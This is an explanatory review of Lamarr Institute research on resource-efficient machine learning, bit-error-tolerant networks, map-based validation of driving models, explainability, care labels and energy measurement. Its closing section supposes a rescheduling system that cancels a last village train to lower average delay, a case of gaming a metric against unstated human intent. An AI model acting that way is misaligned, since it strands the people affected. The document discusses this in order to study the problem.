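The forest can also be made smaller. Buschjäger's *Resource Aware Machine Learning@Lamarr* presents a method that simultaneously removes unnecessary trees, using a penalty that pushes their weights to zero, and adjusts the predictions at the ends of the remaining ones. On census data, the forest shrank from 25 megabytes to 0.06 while accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.3%. On handwritten digits, it shrank from 57 megabytes to 28 while accuracy rose from 96.5% to 98.1%. These results show that a smaller forest need not be less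 accurate, but not that removing trees improves predictions, because the ordinary forest used for comparison had no such adjustment. The microcontrollers Buschjäger lists have at most 2 megabytes of storage, so the census forest would fit on many of them, but the digit forest would fit on none.

### Memory that makes mistakes

Engineers can also save energy by lowering the memory's supply voltage, but then some stored bits flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The usual remedy is to flip random bits during training so that the network adapts to such errors. This takes extra computation, and training with many flips lowers accuracy even when the memory later works perfectly.

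In *Margin-Maximization in Binarized Neural Networks for Optimizing Bit Error Tolerance*, Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to make networks tolerate bit errors without injecting bit flips during training. They used binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and takes up a single bit. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin *m* is the gap between the two highest scores.

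Flipping one weight in the output layer changes a score by 2, because a +1 becomes a −1 or the reverse. If the two highest scores are 60 and 40, the margin is 20. Nine flips can reduce it by at most 18, so the prediction doesn't change, but a tenth could produce a tie. For an even margin *m*, the output layer always tolerates *m*/2 − 1 flips. This guarantee doesn't extend to the whole network, since one flip in an earlier layer can change several inputs to the output layer.

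The same group had first tried to protect every neuron separately. In *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), they proposed a penalty for each neuron whose output a few flips could change. This didn't work, probably because a changed neuron matters only if the change reaches the output and alters the winning class. In 2021 they instead trained for large margins at the output, with the loss

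max(0, *b* − *y*·*ŷ*)

for each class. Here *ŷ* is the score, *y* is +1 for the correct class and −1 for all others, and *b* is a target that the developer chooses. If *b* is 128 and the correct class scores 100, the loss is still 28, even if every other class scores far lower. Training therefore keeps widening the gap after the network has got the answer right.

On small pictures of clothing, networks trained this way were generally more accurate than conventional ones trained with bit flips, as long as no more than 10% of the bits were wrong. On photographs of animals and vehicles, a harder task, the limit was 5%. Combining the new loss with bit flips worked better still. On the clothing pictures, accuracy then dropped sharply at an error rate of 15% or 20%, depending on the network, rather than at 5%. The combination slightly reduced accuracy when the memory made no errors, and this reduction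 was larger on the photographs.

Buschjäger and colleagues simulated the errors and did not measure how much energy a real memory would save. In *Reliable Binarized Neural Networks on Unreliable Beyond Von-Neumann Architecture*, Yayla, Thomann and colleagues came closer to a practical figure, but for speed, not energy. If they accepted an accuracy loss of about 1%, they could speed up the logic operation that replaces multiplication in binarised networks by 50% to 75% for images of clothing and 24% to 38% for photographs.

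### Stopping early and declining to answer

All of these methods fix a model's resource use before deployment. The institute is now working on anytime models, whose resource use can vary from one prediction to the next.

The simplest version is early exit. A developer might add a small classifier after the fourth and eighth layers of a twelve-layer network and stop as soon as one of them reaches a set confidence level. If 60% of pictures exit after four layers and 25% after eight, the network does about half the usual work on average. A difficult picture still takes the full time, so early exit can't guarantee a fast answer when a car has to brake immediately. A random forest comes closer to a true anytime model, because the program can stop at any point and average the predictions of the trees it has evaluated so far.

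The Lamarr Institute also studies abstention, in which a system gives no prediction if it is too uncertain. Suppose a classifier makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 pictures. If it abstains on 100 pictures, including 30 that it would have got wrong, it makes 20 mistakes in the remaining 900, and its error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%. A person or another system then has to handle the 100 pictures, and if that is a large model in a data centre, it may use up the energy saved. Early exit and abstention both depend on accurate confidence estimates, because a network that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will stop early and return it.

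In *Area Presentation*, Chen and Buschjäger (2025) announced recent results on anytime models in image recognition and in work with the institute's industry and production researchers. They listed an energy-aware evaluation as future work, so it was still unclear how much energy these models save in practice.

The area's researchers also work on quantum computing. Today's quantum processors have few qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), limited connections between them, and room for only short sequences of operations, so the researchers break problems into smaller parts that fit. Quantum computing is not yet an obvious way to save energy. In the experiments that Morik and Chen describe, a quantum annealer, a machine specialised in optimisation, drew on the order of 10,000 watts, compared with about 1 watt for an FPGA. The annealer would have to finish about 10,000 times faster to match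 the FPGA's energy use.

### Do large models need the same discipline?

Most of this research began with small devices. In a 2025 book chapter listed by the Lamarr Institute, Morik argues that large models consume too many resources and now need to be made more efficient too. She wants developers to measure and report how much each model uses, so that people can choose the model with the smallest footprint.

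The argument is strongest for models that many people use. Buschjäger estimated that if every car journey in Germany used Tesla's Autopilot, whose chip draws about 57 watts, the chips would need 0.79 terawatt-hours a year. That is roughly 600 times the 1,287 megawatt-hours that Morik and Chen give for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Taken literally, though, the rule of choosing the smallest footprint would always lead to the crudest model. In a family of networks that Buschjäger uses as an example, the largest does about ten times as much arithmetic as the smallest and recognises objects with 75% accuracy instead of 65%. In a car, the extra accuracy may well be worth the energy.

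A more serious objection is that efficiency may not reduce consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using in more places. This is known as the rebound effect. If a company halves the energy per answer and its customers then ask three times as many questions, total consumption rises by half. Dagstuhl's *Resource-Efficient Machine Learning* (2024), the programme of a research seminar, states that the computing needs of powerful models grew by five orders of magnitude in a decade, while hardware improved rapidly. That is consistent with a rebound, but developers might have built larger models anyway.

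The objection is weaker for a solar-powered sensor, which can't use more energy than it collects. But better methods could still lead people to buy more sensors, and making a device also causes emissions. Using Apple's figures for the iPhone 14, Buschjäger calculates that production accounts for 79% of the phone's carbon footprint over three years and use for 18%. Software that halved the energy the phone uses would therefore reduce the total by 9%. Keeping the phone for twice as long would reduce emissions more, so efficient models may help most if they run on old hardware. For a server that runs day and night, use would account for a larger share of the footprint. In either case, Morik's proposal can reduce the energy needed for a given task, but ensuring that the saved energy isn't used for more tasks would require a limit or a price on total consumption.

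Compression might also make models less reliable. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight in fewer bits, and its effect on tolerance to memory errors is hard to predict. If 1% of bits flip, about 8% of 8-bit weights contain an error, compared with 2% of 2-bit weights. But an error in a 2-bit weight moves it by at least a third of its range, while most errors in an 8-bit weight are small.

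In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) tested networks with 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-bit weights and found that using fewer bits does not necessarily make a network more tolerant of errors. The loss from 2021 lowered the accuracy of the multi-bit networks and often prevented them from training successfully. They instead modified the standard loss by subtracting a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that the network had to score the correct class above the others by a wider margin. They also limited how large the scores could get. With 4-bit weights and 1% of bits wrong, this raised accuracy on the clothing pictures by 15%. The benefit was smaller with 8 bits. With 2 bits, a network trained on a harder set of photographs got stuck at about 60% accuracy even with the standard loss.

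A compressed network can still withstand faulty memory if developers train it for this and don't compress it too far. The experiments don't address out-of-distribution robustness, so a network that tolerates flipped bits might still fail on pictures taken in fog. The method also needs a separate score for each of a fixed set of classes. Yayla and Kumar note that it doesn't carry over directly to generative models, including the large language models that Morik wants to make more efficient.

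## Checking, explaining and certifying models

A network that withstands faulty memory can still misclassify a pavement as a road. Researchers at the Lamarr Institute and its predecessor ML2R have studied ways to detect such errors and to give people reasons to trust a finished model. They have compared a model's outputs with street maps, used prior knowledge to explain models, and designed labels for models that people can understand without studying machine learning.

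### Comparing a car's view with a street map

A self-driving car interprets its camera images through semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pavement and so on. Developers usually test such a network on hand-labelled images, which are expensive to produce. In *Street-Map Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021), von Rueden, Wirtz and colleagues instead tried to find the network's errors using OpenStreetMap, a free online map.

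Their program converts the labelled image into a bird's-eye view. It uses the car's GPS position and heading to find the matching piece of the map, then lays one over the other. It leaves out pixels labelled as cars, pedestrians or plants, since these may hide the road. If *S* is the area that the network labels as road, *M* the road area on the map and *D* the area of the hiding objects, the two main scores are

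IoS = |*S* ∩ *M*| / |*S*| and IoM = |*S* ∩ *M*| / (|*M*| − |*M* ∩ *D*|).

Suppose the network labels 100 m² as road, the map shows 120 m² of unobstructed road, and the two overlap on 90 m². IoS is then 90% and IoM 75%. A low IoS suggests that the network has labelled as road areas that are not road, and a low IoM suggests that it has failed to label some of the road. The Dice coefficient combines both into one score, here 2 × 90 / (100 + 120) = 82%.

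The team started from 3,475 scenes in Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street images. In one scene the network had labelled a parking area as road, and IoS was 88%. In another it had missed a side road at a junction, and IoM was 90%. In the examples shown, the areas of disagreement largely matched the errors that the hand-made labels revealed. The earlier *Towards Map-Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation Masks* (2020) had reported such matches only qualitatively. Over the whole data set, flagging only the scenes with the lowest Dice scores made the flagged areas more accurate but reduced the number of scenes flagged.

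The experiment was easier than real use would be. The recorded GPS positions were so imprecise that the map and the hand-made labels had an average Dice score of only 0.50. Von Rueden and colleagues therefore shifted each position to make the map fit the labels as well as possible, which raised the average to 0.88, and then kept only the better half of the scenes, those above 0.91. The method is supposed to work without hand-made labels, but the experiment used them to correct the car's position and select the scenes. The team expects that cars with positioning accurate to a few centimetres won't need the correction, although such cars would still have to drive through places where the map is poor.

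The study did not test wrong or outdated maps, and its selection of scenes probably removed many where the map was wrong. If a city has built a side road since the map was drawn, the program would probably report an error when the network correctly recognises the road. During testing, an engineer can look at the picture and dismiss the alarm, but a moving car would need a rule for deciding whether to trust the map or the network. It is worse if the city has turned a street into a pedestrian zone and the network still labels it as road, because the old map agrees with the network and the program would probably report nothing.

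Even a perfect map doesn't show people. If the network labels a pedestrian in the middle of the street as road, the map also shows road there, and neither score falls. The check can expose mistakes about the layout of streets, but finding the most dangerous mistakes requires another test.

### Using knowledge to explain a model

People who find an error in a model still need to explain it. A common kind of explanation highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the result, but people still have to work out why those parts mattered. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) surveys three ways prior knowledge could help.

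Developers can build the knowledge into the model. One surveyed system, a film recommender, combines users' past choices with a film database in a single graph. It looks for paths through the graph, for instance from a user to a film she liked, to its director, and to another film by the same director. A neural network rates the paths, and the best one also serves as the explanation. The user can follow every step, but she can't see why the network rated this path above the others.

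Researchers can also build the knowledge into the explanation method and leave the model unchanged. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different result. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank's model would have accepted her if she were five years younger, which she can't change. Some methods therefore let the user restrict the search to feasible changes, and the applicant might instead learn that paying off €2,000 of debt would be enough. Which explanation is better depends on the user, because the same restriction could keep an auditor from noticing that the model penalises age.

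The third way runs in the opposite direction, with people using what they learn from an explanation to retrain the model. Some skin cancer images in the training data contain coloured patches next to the lesion, but only in one of the two classes, so a network can score well by looking for patches. After experts marked the patches, researchers added a loss term that penalised any influence of the patches on the result. The retrained model clearly outperformed one trained with an earlier method of this kind. This works for a shortcut that a person can see and recognise as irrelevant, but a faint difference between two cameras might go unnoticed.

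It is hard to establish whether such methods make a model more understandable. Beckh and colleagues point out that the original taxonomy of informed machine learning treats interpretability as a side effect, and they add the explanation method to it as a new place where knowledge can enter. They also explain that to judge whether an explanation is correct, a researcher would have to know how the model reached its result, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Researchers can test whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, but an explanation that people find helpful may still be wrong.

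Some papers in the survey did not evaluate their explanations, and those that did had no agreed measure. In 2023, von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage did not measure interpretability because there was still no agreed measure. Beckh and colleagues warn that adding comprehensible knowledge to an approximate explanation can create a false sense of security. They prefer models that people can understand directly when the stakes are high.

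### Care labels

Some users want to use a model without having it explained, relying on properties that someone else has guaranteed. For them, Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues designed care labels in *Yes We Care!* (2021; journal version 2022). These are short, tested statements of a method's properties and resource needs, modelled on the labels in clothes.

Each label has two parts. The first rates the method according to theory, from A (best) to D, on expressivity (how many kinds of question it can answer), usability, reliability, running time and memory. The ratings come from a database that experts fill with proven results. A method usually has several components, and the worst one normally determines the rating. For the second part, software tests whether a particular program on a particular computer behaves as the theory predicts, and measures the time, memory and energy it uses. Both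 parts are necessary because a proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out bugs in the code.

Morik and colleagues tried this on Markov random fields, the probability models from which the integer versions for small chips derive. They compared two algorithms for computing the probabilities. The junction tree algorithm groups variables into clusters that form a tree and gives exact results. The computation it needs grows exponentially with cluster size: a cluster of 15 variables with two states each already has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Loopy belief propagation passes messages around the original graph. This takes little computation, but if the graph contains loops, the result is an approximation, generally with no limit on the error. Ten experts voted on the ratings, and the measurements come from a grid of 14 × 14 variables.

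| | Junction tree | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | A | A |
| Usability | B | C |
| Reliability | A | D |
| Running time (theory) | D | B |
| Memory (theory) | D | B |
| Reliability tests | Passed | Failed on most data sets |
| Measured time | 9.86 s | 0.0006 s |
| Measured memory | 157 MB | 77 MB |
| Measured energy | 417 Ws | 0.02 Ws |

The exact algorithm took about 16,000 times as long and used about 20,000 times as much energy. To test reliability, the team generated data from grids with known true probabilities and checked whether the program's largest deviation stayed below a threshold. They also checked that training converged. To test the resource ratings, they ran both programs on grids from 2 × 2 to 15 × 15 and fitted linear, quadratic and steeper curves to the measurements. Both programs' resource use grew as the theory predicted.

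Loopy belief propagation passed the reliability tests on some data sets. A tester who happened to choose only those would have approved it, so its theory-based grade of D is a useful safeguard against a lucky choice of test data.

An A for reliability means that the algorithm computes the model's probabilities correctly, not that its predictions are usually right. The rating assumes that the model's graph links the right variables. If a designer forgets that rain affects whether people switch on their phone's torch, the junction tree algorithm still gets an A, because it computes the flawed model's probabilities exactly. Morik and colleagues deliberately left accuracy off these labels because it depends on the data.

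### Why deep networks are harder to label

For deep networks, the theoretical half of the label is largely missing. In *The Care Label Concept* (2021), Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues explain that the known general bounds are the same for different types of network, so they can't justify rating one type A and another C. Computing guarantees for a particular network also takes too long. The team therefore labelled individual trained models, each on a particular data set, using published figures and their own tests.

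One study compared four image recognition networks on ImageNet and graded each property by quartile. MobileNetV3-Large, a network designed for phones, got an A for accuracy (74%), amount of arithmetic and size. It got a D for training energy because training took 35.1 kWh, compared with 6.6 kWh for the older ResNet-18. The tests also showed why energy use should be measured rather than estimated from the amount of arithmetic. MobileNetV3-Large needs about an eighth of ResNet-18's arithmetic per image, but on an ordinary processor it used only 20% less energy.

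With four networks, grading by quartile amounts to ranking them from first to fourth. In one robustness test, the researchers gradually distorted a series of pictures and counted how often the predicted class changed from one picture to the next. It changed in about 7% of cases for MobileNetV3-Large, which got an A or B for robustness, and in about 8% for ResNet-18, which got a C or D. So a small difference can separate a good grade from a bad one, and the best of four fragile networks would still get an A. Morik and colleagues conclude from the tests that deep networks shouldn't be used in safety-critical areas, but a buyer who sees only the A might conclude the opposite. Fixed thresholds, such as a maximum acceptable rate of changed predictions, would make the grades more informative.

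The method is also laborious, because experts have to fill the database and write the checks by hand. Morik and colleagues hope software will eventually generate tests from published proofs and experiments, but they call this a very long-term perspective.

### What users make of the labels

Raphael Fischer of the Lamarr Institute has continued this work with more emphasis on energy. *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks* (Fischer, Jakobs and Morik, 2023) bases part of its method on the EU energy labels found on refrigerators. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people about labels for two image recognition models.

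The interviewees made more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions, and several liked being able to compare models at a glance. They also paid more attention to energy when discussing the labels than when talking about their work in general. But many misread the details. One thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely hallucinates, although it referred to resistance to manipulated inputs. Others couldn't tell how the overall grade combined the individual ones. The interviewees also disagreed about who should issue the labels, and nearly half worried that an issuing authority might be biased or corrupt.

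These are opinions about a prototype from people who volunteered to discuss it. Eleven of the 16 rated themselves as AI engineers or experts and only one as a beginner, so the study provides little evidence about the non-experts for whom Morik designed the labels. It supports the conclusion that practitioners find labels convenient, but Fischer and colleagues go further and regard it as validating labels as a tool for trust. To find out whether labels lead to better decisions, researchers would have to watch people choose models with and without them.

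### From kilowatt-hours to CO₂

An energy label needs an energy figure. Morik and Chen describe the usual estimate, in which researchers multiply the running time by the number of processors and their average power, then adjust for the data centre's overhead. They convert the result into emissions with

tonnes of CO₂e = kWh × (kg of CO₂e per kWh) / 1,000,

where CO₂e, or CO₂ equivalent, includes other greenhouse gases. For the training of GPT-3, Morik and Chen give 552.1 tonnes. Divided by the 1,287 megawatt-hours used, that is about 0.43 kg per kilowatt-hour.

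Buschjäger and Fischer have written a small program, the Lamarr Energy Tracker, that makes such estimates for researchers' own experiments. It builds on CodeCarbon, an existing tool that repeatedly reads the power drawn by a computer's processors, multiplies each reading by the time since the last one, and adds up the results. A researcher adds about three lines to her code and gets a statement to paste into her paper. The example in the Lamarr Institute's *Lamarr Energy Tracker* is an experiment on a laptop processor that used 0.135 kWh. At 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, the tracker's default for Germany, this comes to

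0.135 kWh × 0.38 kg/kWh = 0.051 kg of CO₂e.

The statement includes a warning that the true figure is higher, and Fischer measured how much higher in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025). He plugged a workstation into a cheap energy meter, filmed its display, and ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon consistently underestimated consumption by 20% to 30%, because it misses parts such as the power supply and cooling. A simpler tool, which assumed a constant draw of 300 watts, was wrong by up to 40% in either direction. The most demanding model drew 534 watts.

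If CodeCarbon's error were the same on the laptop, the experiment would have used between 0.17 and 0.19 kWh. The error could be larger, since Fischer found much bigger errors when image classifiers ran without a graphics chip. He tested only one machine, so researchers can't correct every estimate by a fixed percentage. CodeCarbon now also works with smart sockets, which measure the electricity a computer draws. Neither the estimates nor the socket measurements account for emissions from making the computer.

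The tracker is accurate enough to show that one method uses ten times as much energy as another, but a 10% difference between two computers could be an artefact. In the slides *Resource-Aware ML Meetup 2026*, Fischer (2026) calls for an impact statement in every publication and announces automatic tracking on the institute's computing cluster. If researchers adopt these measures, they could at least compare the institute's projects on a common basis.

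### Rules that nobody wrote down

In the preface to the 2025 book on informed machine learning, Schulz and Bauckhage list greater interpretability and explainability among the goals of the approach. According to the book's abstract, the resulting models are also often more robust. Another hope is that built-in knowledge could help align AI with what people intend.

Suppose, for example, that a railway company trains a system to reschedule trains after disruptions and keep the average delay low. Engineers build in the rules that two trains may never occupy the same section of track and that drivers must get their breaks. These rules are correct, and they prevent collisions that a purely data-driven system might risk. Anyone can also check a finished timetable against them.

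One evening, ten trains are 4 minutes late on average, and the last train to a village is 22 minutes late. If the system cancels that train, the average delay for the other nine falls to 2 minutes, but the passengers are stranded. A check against the rules would not catch this, because everyone at the company knew that the last train has to run and nobody thought to write it down.

Once the engineers notice the problem, they can add the missing rule. They could also train the system on dispatchers' choices between pairs of timetables. The dispatchers would probably reject the cancellation even if they had never stated a rule against it, but the engineers would still have no written rule to check the next timetable against.
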